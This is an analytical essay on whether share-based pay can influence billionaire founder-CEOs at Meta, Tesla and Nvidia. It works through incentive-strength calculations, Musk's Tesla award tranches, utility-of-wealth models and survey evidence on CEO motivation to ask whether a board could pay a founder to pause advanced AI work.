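# Whether Pay Incentives Move Billionaire Founder-CEOs, and Whether New Pay Could Make Them Pause AI

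## The claim that pay cannot move a billionaire founder

Executive compensation is the pay that a company's directors set for its top managers. In large American companies, most of it comes as shares or as options, which are rights to buy shares later at a fixed price. The idea is that a chief executive who grows richer when the shareholders do will want the same things as them. Boards developed this system for hired managers who owned very little of the companies they ran. It is much more doubtful whether it influences a founder-CEO, a chief executive who founded the company (or is treated as its founder) and still owns a large block of its shares.

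Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Elon Musk of Tesla and Jensen Huang of Nvidia are founder-CEOs who each own stock worth more than $100 billion. Their companies build or supply a good part of the world's advanced AI, so their pay is of interest to anyone who wants a pause. A pause here means a deliberate halt, for safety reasons, to training, releasing or supplying advanced AI. If pay influences a founder's decisions, a board could in principle write a contract that reduces how much money he would lose by pausing. If it does not, directors, investors and officials should spend their effort elsewhere.

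### Why boards pay in shares

Adam Smith complained in 1776 that directors who manage "other people's money" would never watch it as anxiously as partners watch their own. Jensen and Meckling's *Theory of the Firm* (1976) opens with that passage and turns the complaint into a theory. It defines an agency relationship as a contract in which principals (here the shareholders) engage an agent (the manager) to act for them and give him some authority to decide. But the manager has interests of his own. If he owns the whole company and spends $1 million of its money on a needlessly grand office, he bears the full cost. Once he has sold nine-tenths of the shares to outsiders, he still enjoys the whole office but bears only $100,000 of the cost, so he will want to spend more on such things. Owners can monitor the manager, and he can bind himself with promises, but both cost money and some loss remains.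 Jensen and Meckling call the total "agency costs".

A manager who owns shares bears part of the cost of his own decisions. Stulz (2025), in *The Lessons of Michael C. Jensen*, describes how Jensen pressed this idea on American business. In 1990, Jensen and a co-author argued that companies should stop paying their chief executives like bureaucrats.

In 2018 Tesla's board promised Musk options on the company's shares if he met certain conditions, an arrangement called a pay award. *Tornetta v. Musk* (McCormick 2024), the court ruling in a shareholder's suit to cancel the award, sets out its terms. The award was divided into twelve tranches, each covering 1% of Tesla's shares. To earn a tranche, Musk had to meet two milestones: Tesla's market capitalization, the total value of its shares, had to rise by another $50 billion, and either its revenue or a measure of its profit had to reach a set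 level. The tranche then vested, meaning the options became Musk's.

Musk also already owned 21.9% of Tesla outright. Marginal pay is the extra money a founder receives for one more step of performance, on top of what the existing stake yields. Incentive strength is the number of dollars a founder gains from both sources when the company's value rises by $100. Musk's existing stake alone gave him an incentive strength of nearly $22.

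Edmans, Gabaix and Jenter (2017), in *Executive Compensation*, write that pay can attract someone to a post, retain them, or align their incentives, which means influencing what they decide while they hold it. A founder already holds the post, so only the last two apply. Pay can retain a founder without changing his decisions. Musk might stay at Tesla because of an award and still run it exactly as he would have anyway. Pausing AI would require a founder to decide differently, so proof that pay retains founders is not proof that it could make them pause.

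Edmans and colleagues call all three considerations "mostly irrelevant" when the chief executive is also the controlling shareholder. They were writing about private firms, where an owner sets his own salary to suit his taxes and his need for cash. Their description fits Zuckerberg best among the heads of the three AI companies, because Meta's share structure gives him voting control.

Voting control means having enough votes to decide or block shareholder decisions. A founder's share of the votes can far exceed their share of ownership. Meta has dual-class shares, meaning the founder's shares carry more votes each than ordinary ones. According to Meta's *Proxy Statement* (2026), a block of 12 million of Zuckerberg's Class B shares is 0.5% of the company's stock but carries about 2.1% of its votes. He owns roughly 13% of Meta, according to *Meta executives could earn nearly $1 billion each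 if they hit goals* (Zillman, 2026). Yet he casts more than 61% of the votes, according to the shareholders who proposed one vote per share in PRI's *Give Each Share an Equal Vote at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)*. Meta's board opposes the change. Musk has no such arrangement at Tesla, where he casts about a fifth of the votes, and his weaker control explains much of what he has asked for.

### The case that more pay changes nothing

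The sceptical claim is that billionaire founders gain too little from extra pay for it to affect what they do. Zuckerberg's fortune stood at about $187 billion in March 2026, and another ten billion would not change where he lives, whom he can hire or what he can buy. The same goes for Musk and Huang. People in that position still want control of the company, standing among rivals, and the success of a project that has taken up most of their adult lives, none of which a pay committee can hand out in cash. On this view, those wants drive their decisions. *Shoot-the-moon goals*, an essay in the newspaper DT Next, puts the argument in everyday terms, questioning whether Musk would work any less hard for a billion dollars, or even for one dollar, than for a trillion.

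Mark Zuckerberg works for a $1 salary, which he requested. He also gets no bonus or new shares because, according to Meta's pay committee, the shares he already owns align his interests with those of other shareholders. In March 2026, Meta offered six other senior executives, but not Zuckerberg, options that pay out in full only if the company reaches a value of $9 trillion by 2031. Robin Ferracone, a pay consultant, told Zillman that the options aligned the other executives' interests with those of Zuckerberg, who had "so much riding on this" through ownership.

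The most careful case for doubting that pay can move a billionaire founder is McCormick's ruling against Musk's 2018 award. She reasoned that his 21.9% stake already gave him "every incentive" to make Tesla grow, since each extra $50 billion of market value made him more than $10 billion richer. The directors had never asked whether the award was necessary. She drew on a brief by the law professor Charles Elson, who argued that boards adopted share pay to solve a specific problem, which was that professional managers had "little skin in the game". A founder who owns a fifth of the company does not have that problem. Musk had also said throughout that he would stay at Tesla with or without the award.

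McCormick assumed that Musk responds to money, and reasoned that his existing stake had already given him the motive. Her reasoning is therefore incompatible with the claim that billions mean nothing to him. The difference matters for a pause because a founder motivated by his stake loses heavily when a pause lowers the share price. A board that wants the pause has to offer him more than he would lose, but no offer will move a founder who no longer responds to money.

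The best testimony for the wider doubt that pay can move a billionaire founder comes from Musk and Tesla's chair, Robyn Denholm. In October 2025, weeks before shareholders voted on a new award, Musk told investors, "It's not like I'm going to go spend the money." According to Michigan Public's *Tesla shareholders approve Elon Musk's trillion-dollar pay package* (2025), he said he would not feel comfortable building a "robot army" at Tesla without a strong influence over it. In an interview that Tesla filed with its voting materials, Denholm said it was "a little bit weird" to discuss dollars when the subject was votes. Both had a reason to talk this way, because a request for influence over robots is easier to defend to shareholders than a request for a trillion dollars.

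### The case that pay still matters

But Musk fights for his pay. Meridian Compensation Partners (2025), a pay consultancy, reports that his terms for staying at Tesla were at least 25% of the votes and an assurance that the company would pay him for past work in line with the 2018 award, which McCormick had cancelled. He raised the possibility of pursuing other interests if Tesla did not meet these terms. The directors formed a committee in response, and it produced an award that could reach about a trillion dollars. The board presented the shareholder vote as a choice about whether to retain and motivate Musk, and 75% of the votes cast were in favour of the award. Gongloff (2026), a columnist critical of the arrangement, noted that Tesla valued Musk's pay for 2025 alone at $158 billion.

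Hard bargaining shows that a founder wants an award, but it is weaker evidence that the award changes his decisions. Shares bring both money and votes, so an outsider cannot tell from the bargaining alone which of them Musk wanted. On what Edmans and colleagues call the "rent extraction" view, executives in effect write their own contracts, and a very large award reflects their power over the board. The history of the 2018 award gives that view some support. McCormick found that Musk's opening proposal was the only one the directors seriously considered until he changed it himself six months later. The directors said they wanted him fully engaged at Tesla, but they never asked him to commit any amount of time.

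The Delaware Supreme Court overturned her ruling in *In re Tesla, Inc. Derivative Litigation* (2025), reinstating the award and granting the shareholder nominal damages. The justices agreed that Musk's existing stake was a "powerful incentive", in the words of Fenwick's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Court of Chancery’s Rescission*, but held that it could not replace payment for the years of work that followed. The decision settled what Tesla owed Musk, but the justices did not need to decide whether he would have worked any differently without the award.

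The better argument that pay can move a billionaire founder comes from McCormick's findings of fact. She accepted that Musk sincerely wants to settle Mars as a refuge for humanity, partly because he fears that AI could wipe people out. He believes he has a moral duty to direct his wealth to that end, and he regards work at Tesla as worth his time only if it generates more resources for it. A settlement on another planet could absorb any fortune, whereas somebody who wants houses and aircraft runs out of things to buy, so the next hundred billion may count nearly as much to him as the last. McCormick did not think Tesla's shareholders had any reason to fund the project, but that is an objection to the price and doesn't weaken the evidence of his motive.

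It is unclear how far this point applies beyond Musk. Zuckerberg's expensive project is AI, and Meta pays for it, with capital spending that could reach $135 billion in 2026. A founder in that position needs a rich company much more than a larger personal fortune, so awarding him shares would do little for the project.

Pay can also appeal to a founder's pride. Edmans, Gosling and Jenter, in *CEO Compensation*, report from a survey of British directors and investors that chief executives value pay as fair acknowledgement of success, apart from what it buys. That motive could persist at any level of wealth. Antonio Gracias, a Tesla director, similarly testified that the board designed the 2018 milestones to give Musk the "dopamine hits" he needed. If that is right, the targets may have motivated Musk more than the money did, and a board could perhaps get the same effect with much less pay.

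### What a pause would mean at Meta, Tesla and Nvidia

Meta trains its own frontier models, the most capable general AI systems of their time, and says its aim is "personal superintelligence". A pause would mean stopping a training run or withholding a finished model from release. Because Zuckerberg has voting control, other shareholders could not force him to pause or reverse his decision if he did. He would also bear around 13% of any fall in Meta's value.

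A pause at Tesla would mean holding back new self-driving software or Optimus, its humanoid robot, or stopping work on the AI that controls its cars and robots. It would not affect Grok, the chatbot that competes with the leading models, because Grok belongs to xAI, Musk's frontier AI company, which SpaceX acquired in February 2026. Tesla's directors therefore have no say over Musk's most advanced AI work. For a while, a merger of Tesla and SpaceX looked likely to change this, but Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Elon Musk's dream to consolidate his business empire hit a wall*, reported that the companies ended their talks on 7 December 2026. Musk casts more than 80% of the votes at SpaceX, so any pay meant to slow Grok would have to come from a board whose members he can outvote. At Tesla, one of the targets in his pay award is the sale of a million robots, which gives him a reason to keep developing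 them.

Nvidia designs the chips on which other companies train and run their models. Huang told investors in 2026 that its platform "powers every frontier and open source model". That is a sales pitch, but the same results reported revenue of $81.6 billion in a single quarter (NVIDIA, 2026). A pause at Nvidia would mainly mean selling no more advanced chips, or none to customers who train the largest models. That would slow many companies at once, and it would reduce sales more directly than delaying one product would. Huang owns about 3.5% of the company and does not control a majority of votes, so if he stopped selling its main product, the other shareholders could replace the board.

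### The order in which to judge

Whether new pay would bring about any of these halts depends first on how much it adds to what a founder's existing stake already yields. An award that adds a few cents to each of those dollars is unlikely to change much, whatever its headline value, and the founders differ widely on this measure. The effect then depends on whether more money still motivates people this rich. A large award might work on one founder and not on another.

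The rival motives need testing next, first control, then status and mission. What founders say about themselves during a pay dispute is poor evidence. Decisions in which a founder gave up one thing, such as money, to keep another, such as control, are better evidence. Musk's past awards can then be compared with his conduct, since they set explicit targets and enough years have passed to ask what he did differently because of them. The record of what has halted AI work at the three companies belongs after that, because pay may have had no part in it.

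A new contract is worth drafting only after that. It has to make pausing cost the founder less than continuing, including the loss on the existing stake, and it has to remain enforceable against a founder who can outvote the directors offering it.

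## Measuring what a pay award adds to the shares a founder already owns

Comparing a pay award with a founder's existing stake requires little more than the number of shares the founder owns, the share price and the terms of the award, all of which American listed companies must publish.

### The formula

Incentive strength has two parts, one from the stake and one from pay:

> Incentive strength = 100 × (founder's share of the company + change in the value of his pay ÷ change in the value of the company)

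Someone who owns 10% of a company and receives no shares as pay has an incentive strength of $10 for each $100 rise in the company's value. If the board gives them another 1% of the shares without conditions, the figure rises to $11. The calculation is harder for an award that pays only at a milestone, because it adds nothing for some rises in value and a great deal for others. It helps to choose a specific rise, say from $1.6 trillion to $2 trillion, and calculate what the award pays for it. A fixed salary doesn't count, because it stays the same whatever the company is worth. Votes don't count either, so Zuckerberg's voting majority at Meta doesn't raise his figure.

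The measure goes back to 1990, when Michael Jensen and Kevin Murphy estimated that a typical American chief executive gained $3.25 for every $1,000 that shareholders gained, an incentive strength of about 33 cents per $100. Brian Hall and Jeffrey Liebman replied in 1998 that a tiny fraction of a very large company is still a lot of money. They calculated how much a chief executive gains when the share price moves by a typical amount, and found that the gains were often in the millions of dollars. Almost all of the effect came from shares and options the executives already held.

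Each measure suits a different kind of decision. A needlessly grand office costs the same at a small company as at a large one, so the relevant measure is the fraction of that cost the CEO bears. A pause would probably lower the whole company's value by some percentage, so the better measure is how much the CEO gains or loses when the share price moves 1%.

### Nvidia: a year's pay against a few cents on the share price

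NVIDIA's *Notice of 2026 Annual Meeting of Stockholders* (2026) lists Huang's holding as 870,604,104 shares on 23 March 2026, or 3.58% of the total. About 59 million of those belong to a charitable foundation. He and his wife sit on its board but have no financial interest in its shares. Excluding them, he holds about 812 million shares, or 3.34%, so his incentive strength is $3.34 per $100 change in shareholder value. That is about ten times Jensen and Murphy's typical figure, before counting any pay.

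Nvidia's shares closed at $187.67 on 23 January 2026. At that price Huang's holding was worth about $152 billion, so a 1% rise in the share price would make him about $1.52 billion richer. Around 140 million of the shares are held in irrevocable family trusts. If Huang cares only about money he could spend himself, those shares don't count, and the gain from a 1% rise drops to about $1.26 billion. The conclusions below are the same with either figure.

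Nvidia reported pay of $36.3 million for Huang for fiscal 2026, which ended on 25 January. His existing shares gain that much when the share price rises by four and a half cents. Even if Nvidia had paid him the whole $36.3 million in shares, he would have received roughly 193,000 of them, adding less than a tenth of a cent to his incentive strength.

Nvidia's pay committee did link Jensen Huang's pay to results, making 96% of his target pay for the year depend on the company's performance. One share award depends on a year's operating profit and vests over four years. Another depends on how Nvidia's three-year shareholder return ranks against the rest of the S&P 500, and a cash bonus depends on revenue. This would be a strong incentive for a hired manager who started with no shares.

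The limits on this pay also matter for a pause, because Nvidia could have lost a quarter of its fiscal 2026 sales without reducing Huang's bonus. Revenue of $100 billion would have earned him half of the target bonus, $130 billion all of it, and $160 billion double, the most the plan would pay. Revenue came in at $215.9 billion. Under the profit goal, the number of shares stopped growing at $96 billion of operating profit, and Nvidia made $137.3 billion. Well before the year's results came in, more revenue or profit would no longer have raised his pay under either goal.

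The committee had set those upper goals higher, at $190 billion of revenue and $120 billion of profit. Both came down automatically when the US government placed new export controls on Nvidia's H20 chips. Nvidia's pay plan therefore already protects its executives from a halt in sales, provided a government orders it.

Huang's target cash bonus for fiscal 2027 is $4 million and again depends on revenue. A half-cent rise in the share price would add as much to the value of his shares. On the previous year's scale, revenue had to be $30 billion higher to earn the maximum bonus instead of the target, so a bonus of this size would pay him about 13 cents for each additional $1,000 of sales. That seems unlikely to change any decision about selling chips.

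### Meta: nothing to add

Meta gives Zuckerberg only a $1 salary and his security, so the pay part of the formula is zero. His incentive strength is just his share of the company, about $13 of every $100 Meta gains in value. If nearly all of his fortune of roughly $187 billion in March 2026 was Meta stock, a 1% rise in the price was then worth almost $1.9 billion to him.

Meta's pay committee has good reason to rely on the shares Zuckerberg already owns. He gains about $13 for every $100 Meta adds in value. To raise that to $14, Meta would have to give him another 1% of the company, about $14 billion of stock at its March value. Even without a new award, his 13% would be worth about $1.17 trillion if Meta reached the $9 trillion target in its other executives' options. That is more than Musk's award would be worth at its maximum.

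Mark Zuckerberg's pay gives him no reason to choose or avoid an AI pause, but his Meta shares give him a reason to avoid one. If a pause cut Meta's value by 10%, he would lose about $19 billion.

### Tesla: an award that grows until it rivals the stake

Tesla is the only one of the three where pay is large enough to need careful treatment. Tesla's *Form 8-K* (2025) describes the shareholder-approved award of 423,743,904 restricted shares, which Musk cannot sell and may still lose. They come in 12 equal tranches, each about 1% of the company.

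As in 2018, each tranche requires Tesla to reach both a target market value and operational milestones. The first tranche requires a value of $2 trillion, each of the next nine another $500 billion, and each of the last two another $1 trillion, for a final target of $8.5 trillion. The first tranche also requires any one of 12 operational milestones, the second any two, and so on up to all 12.

Four of the operational milestones concern products: 20 million vehicles delivered, 10 million active subscriptions to Tesla's self-driving software, a million robots delivered, and a million robotaxis in commercial service. The other eight concern profit, on a measure that leaves out interest, tax and some other costs. They start at $50 billion over four consecutive quarters and climb to $400 billion, which Tesla must reach in three separate periods. Musk has ten years from 3 September 2025 to do all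 this. For the last two tranches, he must also produce a plan for his succession that the directors approve.

Tesla was worth about $1.6 trillion on 3 November 2026 (Kirkham, 2026, *Musk's pay under a SpaceX-Tesla merger*). Tesla has no special class of shares with extra votes, so Musk's fifth of the votes means he owns about a fifth of the company. If Tesla's value rises to $2 trillion, his existing stake gains a fifth of the $400 billion increase, or $80 billion. The first tranche of the award, if he has also met one operational milestone, is 1% of $2 trillion, or $20 billion. His incentive strength over that step, per $100 of added value, is $20 from the stake and at most $5 from the award.

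The actual figure is well below $5, because Tesla will pay Musk only for growth in the share price since the grant. When a tranche vests, Tesla deducts $334.09 per share, the price on the day of the grant, by keeping some of the shares unless Musk chooses to pay in cash. The award therefore works much like an option. The deduction comes to about $11.8 billion a tranche, so at a market value of $2 trillion the first tranche is worth about $8.2 billion. That adds $2 to his incentive strength, a tenth of what his existing stake gives him.

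The award matters more as Tesla's value rises. Each new milestone gives Musk another 1% of a more valuable company, and the tranches he has already earned also rise in value. The calculations below start from a value of $1.6 trillion and assume that Tesla meets its operational milestones along the way.

| Tesla's value | Tranches earned | Gain on a one-fifth stake | Award after the deduction | Award compared with gain on the stake |
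|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2 trillion | 1 | $80 billion | $8 billion | 10% |
| $3 trillion | 3 | $280 billion | $55 billion | 20% |
| $5 trillion | 7 | $680 billion | $267 billion | 39% |
| $6.5 trillion | 10 | $980 billion | $532 billion | 54% |
| $8.5 trillion | 12 | $1,380 billion | $878 billion | 64% |

For each $100 the company gains in value over the whole climb to $8.5 trillion, the award adds nearly $13 to the $20 Musk gains from his existing stake. Over the last trillion, from $7.5 trillion to $8.5 trillion, it adds about $18, because he receives the final tranche and also gains from the rise in the eleven he already has. These figures slightly overstate his gain, since new shares dilute the ones he has. Kirkham reported that, by the board's figures, Musk would have about 29% of the votes if he earned the whole award, rather than the 32% from adding its 12% to his fifth.

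Tesla's starting value has also changed. Its shares fell by more than 10% when its merger talks with SpaceX ended in December 2026, as Quiroz-Gutierrez reported. If they had otherwise held their November level, Tesla would now be worth about $1.4 trillion. Reaching the first milestone would then add about $110 billion to the value of the existing stake, while the award would still add about $8 billion. The further Tesla is from its first target, the smaller the award is relative to the gain on the existing stake.

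Three of the 12 operational milestones are AI products: the driving software, the robots and the robotaxis. If Musk permanently paused all three, he could still earn up to nine tranches by meeting the other milestones. At a company value of $8.5 trillion, the three lost tranches would be worth about $220 billion after the deduction. In practice the loss would be larger, since it is difficult to see how Tesla would reach that value, or a profit of $400 billion, by selling cars alone.

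A government-imposed halt would cost Musk less. Tesla's contract has a clause for events outside the company's control, including laws and regulations that restrict self-driving software, robots or robotaxis. If such an event substantially harms Tesla's chances of meeting one of these product goals, then from September 2028 Musk can earn tranches on market value alone, as long as the one-year average also clears the target. A pause he chose himself would presumably not qualify. Nvidia's terms also favor a government-imposed halt over a voluntary one.

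If Tesla's market value rises 1% from $1.6 trillion, Musk's stake gains about $3.2 billion, roughly twice what Huang or Zuckerberg gains from a 1% rise in his own company. Among these founders, Musk has the largest award, and his existing shares also give him the most to lose from a pause. Nothing he earns at SpaceX, including awards from its board, counts towards the Tesla targets.

### Pay weighs most just below a milestone

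The sums above are averages over long steps, but the award's value jumps at each milestone. As the company's value rises from $1.99 trillion to the first milestone of $2 trillion, Musk's own shares gain $2 billion. The first tranche, which pays nothing at $1.99 trillion, becomes worth about $8.2 billion. He gains more than $10 billion from a $10 billion rise, so over this short stretch his incentive strength is above $100 and the award adds about four times as much as his existing shares. Just past the milestone, his incentive strength drops, because the next tranche is $500 billion away and the one he has earned behaves like an extra 1% of the company.

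Tesla made the threshold less abrupt by using averages. The company meets a value milestone only when its average value over the past six months and its average over the past 30 days both reach the target, so Musk can't earn a tranche with one good day. But this creates a period of several months in which a fall in the share price would cost him unusually much, and announcing a pause would very likely cause one. Once Tesla has met a milestone, it still counts if the shares later fall. A pause would therefore cost Musk most in the months before a milestone and least in the months just after one.

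The operational milestones also work as thresholds. Suppose Tesla has been worth $5 trillion for long enough and has met six of the 12. Meeting the next one would release a tranche worth about $38 billion after the deduction. If the nearest is the millionth robot, stopping deliveries a few thousand short would cost Musk that whole sum, or at least delay it. A drop of nearly 4% in Tesla's value would reduce his stake by the same amount. An award that looks modest on average can therefore be decisive for one product in one year, so a director assessing how pay affects a pause decision needs to know how close Tesla is to its targets at the time.

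People could disagree about whether Tesla has met a target. For the award, Tesla defined a robot as any mobile physical product that uses AI, apart from vehicles, so the million robots need not be humanoids. One car can count towards three milestones if its owner subscribes to the driving software and the car then operates as a robotaxi. The directors who administer the award have the final say on what counts, and their independence matters because a single milestone could be worth billions of dollars. Ira Ehrenpreis, who chairs Tesla's compensation committee, joined the board of SpaceX in February 2026, according to Lambert (2026), in *Tesla (TSLA) proxy shows a board getting ready for a SpaceX merger*.

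### What companies report is not what founders receive

American companies report a share award at its estimated value on the day of the grant, long before anyone knows what it will pay. Lambert described Musk's pay for 2025 as $158 billion "on paper", which is about right. By November 2026, Musk had received nothing from that pay. He takes no salary and had earned none of the 12 tranches. Tesla's other award to him in 2025 was an interim grant of 96 million shares, and Tesla reported that he forfeited all of it in April 2026, after the Delaware courts restored his 2018 options.

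Estimates for the performance award alone differ by a factor of more than ten. Tesla's preliminary accounting value was $87.75 billion, an estimate of what the award was worth at the time, given how uncertain the payout was. Meridian Compensation Partners' *Tesla Shareholders Approve 2025 CEO Performance Award* gives about $141.5 billion, the number of shares multiplied by their price on the day of the grant. Tesla will deduct that price from every share, so an award paid out that day would have been worth nothing. The widely quoted trillion dollars is 12% of $8.5 trillion, which falls to $878 billion after the deduction.

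Musk would also have to wait for the shares he earns. Those earned in the first five years vest in March 2033 and later ones in September 2035, provided that he is still running Tesla or holds another senior post there approved by the directors. A sum that arrives in ten years, if he stays and the shares keep their value, should count for less than the same sum in stock he owns today.

At Nvidia, the reported figure has instead been too low. The shares Huang earned for the period that ended in January 2026 included a batch granted three years earlier. Over those three years, Nvidia's shares returned 1,055%, and Huang received one and a half times the target number of shares, so he ended up with many times what Nvidia had reported as pay when it made the grant. This is the best reason to suspect that $36.3 million understates what his pay adds to his wealth. But even if the whole amount grew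 tenfold, to $363 million, it would only match what his existing shares gain when the price rises by about a quarter of 1%.

The right figure to use for a decision about a pause is how much the decision changes the founder's expected pay, rather than any of the reported values. Suppose Musk thinks he has a 60% chance of earning the first Tesla tranche, and that a pause in robot production would cut this to 40%. The pause would then cost him a fifth of $8.2 billion in expected pay, or about $1.6 billion. If it also took 10% off a company worth $1.6 trillion, his existing shares would lose $32 billion, about twenty times as much.

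## Judging whether more money still motivates the very rich

If a pause cost Musk $32 billion, he would still own about $288 billion of Tesla shares, and his daily life would probably not change. Whether he would care depends on how much he still values money. Few economists dispute that money has diminishing marginal utility, meaning each extra dollar adds less to a person's satisfaction than the one before, since people buy what they want most first. But they disagree about how quickly the value of a dollar falls, and any conclusion about billionaires depends heavily on that.

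### How much a billion dollars weighs

A common assumption, which the mathematician Daniel Bernoulli proposed in 1738, is that satisfaction rises with the logarithm of wealth, so equal percentage gains add equal satisfaction whatever a person starts with. A gain of $1 billion is 0.5% of a $200 billion fortune. By this rule, it matters about as much to the billionaire as $500 does to a saver with $100,000. Both would welcome the gain, but few people would give up their life's work for it.

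Huang's pay for fiscal 2026 was about $36 million and his holding was worth about $152 billion, so the pay was like $24 to a saver with $100,000. The first tranche of Musk's Tesla award would be worth about $8.2 billion when his existing shares were worth $400 billion, which is like $2,050 to the same saver.

By the same rule, going from $200 billion to $400 billion adds as much satisfaction as going from $100,000 to $200,000, because both double the person's wealth. So diminishing marginal utility does not by itself show that a billionaire has enough. If his utility is logarithmic, a large enough award relative to his wealth can always tempt him.

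Musk's full award would raise his Tesla wealth by about half, from $1.7 trillion to nearly $2.6 trillion, if the company reached a market value of $8.5 trillion. But he would receive it only after growth in his existing shares had multiplied that wealth fivefold from its November 2026 level. The award is worth 64% as much as the gain on those shares in dollars, but only 25% as much in logarithms, which measure proportional changes in wealth. Counting his SpaceX shares would make the award's proportional effect smaller still.

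The value of a dollar might also fall faster than the logarithm implies. Economists usually write the value of one more dollar as 1 ÷ wealth^γ, where a higher γ (gamma) means a faster fall. The logarithm is the case where γ is 1, so doubling a person's wealth halves the value of their next dollar. If γ is 2, doubling their wealth cuts that value to a quarter. The table lists gains to someone with $200 billion and the gains that would please the saver equally.

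| γ | Another $1 billion | Another $200 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (logarithm) | $500 | $100,000 |
| 1.5 | 35 cents | $41 |
| 2 | a fortieth of a cent | 2.5 cents |

If γ is 2, the satisfaction money can bring has an upper limit, and a person with $200 billion is very close to it. Unlimited money would please him only as much as five cents would please a saver with $100,000, so no pay award could persuade him to give up anything he values. Sceptics of founders' pay are in effect claiming that γ is well above 1 for such people.

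Richard Layard, Guy Mayraz and Stephen Nickell estimated γ at 1.26 in 2008 by combining six large surveys of self-reported happiness, which covered more than 50 countries. At that value, an extra billion dollars is worth about as much to the billionaire as $11 is to the saver. But the surveys measured the incomes of ordinary people, and extending the result to a fortune two million times larger is close to guesswork. Extra money could also lose its value more slowly for a founder than for most people if he wants it for something enormous, as Musk does for Mars.

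Losses would also matter less to the very rich if the value of extra money falls steeply as wealth grows. If another $19 billion would mean nothing to Zuckerberg, then losing $19 billion because a pause cut Meta's value by 10% should not bother him much either. His shares would then be a weak obstacle to a pause, and his decision would depend on other motives. Paying him $19 billion would make up for the financial loss however steeply the value of money falls, because he would be exactly as rich as before. The steepness does affect how much more he would have to be paid for everything else he would give up by pausing, such as Meta's place in the race to build advanced AI.

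### When the percentage is what counts

In a 2009 model of executive pay by Alex Edmans, Xavier Gabaix and Augustin Landier, a chief executive's satisfaction is money multiplied by a factor that rises with leisure. An easier life is therefore worth a percentage of his wealth to him, which is plausible because rich people give up more dollars for a free afternoon than poor people do. Many earlier models instead treated effort as a fixed cost in dollars. In those models, if an easier life is worth $1 million to him, the board has to put slightly more than $1 million at stake, however rich he is.

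In this model, the chief executive's decisions also change the company's value by a percentage, so the two percentages can be compared directly. Suppose neglecting the company is worth 5% of his wealth to him and would cut its value by 10%. He will do the work if his wealth falls by at least 0.5% for every 1% fall in the company's value. Someone with half his wealth in the company's shares and half in the bank just meets that condition.

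From this, the paper proposed a practical measure of incentives, the change in an executive's wealth when the company's value changes by 1%, divided by his annual pay. Dividing by pay suits hired managers, whose total wealth is usually private. But the result is absurdly large for Zuckerberg, whose pay is $1, so for founders it makes more sense to divide by wealth.

Nearly all of Zuckerberg's wealth is in Meta and most of Huang's is in Nvidia, so a 1% rise in his company's share price makes each of them about 1% richer. Granting them more ordinary shares can't increase that percentage. If Meta gave Zuckerberg another 1% of the company, his incentive would be stronger by the dollar measure. But he would also be richer, so a 1% rise in the share price would still add about 1% to his wealth, and his incentive would be unchanged in the percentage model.

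Milestones can raise the figure above 1%, because an award that pays nothing until the company grows can make the CEO's wealth in the company rise by a larger percentage than the company's value. The first tranche of Musk's Tesla award has only a small effect. If Tesla grows from $1.6 trillion to $2 trillion, a rise of 25%, his Tesla wealth rises by 25% without the award and by about 27.6% with it.

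Under the model, buying a pause could also be expensive. The satisfaction of building AI, rather than leisure, tempts a founder not to pause. If Zuckerberg valued carrying on at 20% of his $187 billion fortune, and a pause would cost him $19 billion on his shares, Meta would have to pay him about $37 billion for the lost satisfaction and $19 billion for the shares. The total of $56 billion is roughly 4% of the company. The 20% is invented for illustration, but the price rises with wealth for any percentage. It would be much lower if the value he placed on the work did not grow with his fortune.

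### What directors and investors think motivates a chief executive

These models assume that money motivates chief executives mainly through what it can buy, but few researchers had asked the people who set the pay whether that is true. In November and December 2020, Edmans and colleagues put that question to 1,312 non-executive directors of 421 companies listed in London and to 556 investors in British shares. They received answers from 203 directors (15.5%) and 159 investors (28.6%), and then interviewed 14 of them. A third of the directors chaired their board's pay committee.

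One question was what motivates chief executives to perform strongly. Respondents rated seven possible motives from −2 (not at all important) to 2 (very important). The average ratings were:

| Motive | Directors | Investors |
|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic motivation | 1.55 | 1.50 |
| Personal reputation | 1.40 | 1.60 |
| Bonuses, shares or future pay rises | 0.98 | 0.83 |
| Competition in the industry | 0.62 | 0.82 |
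| The total amount of pay | 0.55 | 0.21 |
| The chance of moving to a bigger company | −0.53 | 0.37 |
| The risk of being fired | −0.88 | −0.20 |

Intrinsic motivation means wanting to do the work well for its own sake. More than nine in ten directors and more than nine in ten investors rated it important, and the same was true of reputation. Both groups put these two motives at the top. The investors' agreement is useful because directors might like to think that the person they appointed is above money, while investors had less reason to flatter anyone.

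Pay incentives ranked third, but 76% of directors and 68% of investors still called them important. Almost nine in ten in each group also gave motivating the chief executive to raise long-term value as a reason for tying part of the pay to results. Another reason, raised in the interviews, was that a person who loves the work may do things that lose money, such as research for scientific curiosity or making a better product than customers will pay for. A founder who spends heavily on AI because he finds it thrilling would fit this description, and shareholders might want to use pay to restrain him.

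About three-quarters of the directors had at some point paid a chief executive less than they wanted to, mostly because they expected shareholders or their advisers to object. Of those directors, 42% said the chief executive became less motivated, 41% said the lower pay did no harm, and only 7% said the chief executive left. Standard theory doesn't easily explain the reported loss of motivation, because in most models motivation depends on how pay changes with results, and a lower total makes no difference.

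### Pay as recognition

Edmans and colleagues explain this by the wish for fair acknowledgement, or the recognition motive. They suggest that chief executives compare their pay with several reference points, including what they think they contributed, what their peers earn and what they earned last year. Falling short of any of these hurts:

> Felt value of pay = pay − the sum of (weight × shortfall) over all the reference points

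An executive who receives $10 million but believes his contribution was worth $20 million has a shortfall of $10 million. If the formula gives that shortfall a weight of 0.5, the $10 million he received feels like $5 million. The formula does not include whether he needs the money. One director in the survey called comparison with other executives a matter of pride, summed up as "why does he earn more than me?"

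By this argument, a board might pay a founder who already owns a fortune in shares as a form of recognition. A rising share price makes him richer without anyone deciding to reward him, whereas directors have to approve a bonus, shareholders get to vote on it, and the company publishes the amount. The paper's closest example to the three AI founders is Larry Ellison of Oracle, who owned more than $100 billion of its shares and collected over $1 billion a year in dividends, but still received a cash bonus of several million dollars in a typical year. The bonus can't have affected what he could buy. It might have been recognition, but a founder with that much influence over his company could also have been paid simply because nobody objected.

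Musk's demand that Tesla pay him for his past work, in line with the 2018 award that McCormick had cancelled, seems to fit the recognition motive. Zuckerberg's pay is harder to explain this way, because he asked for a $1 salary and receives no new shares. Either he does not need this kind of thanks or he gets it elsewhere.

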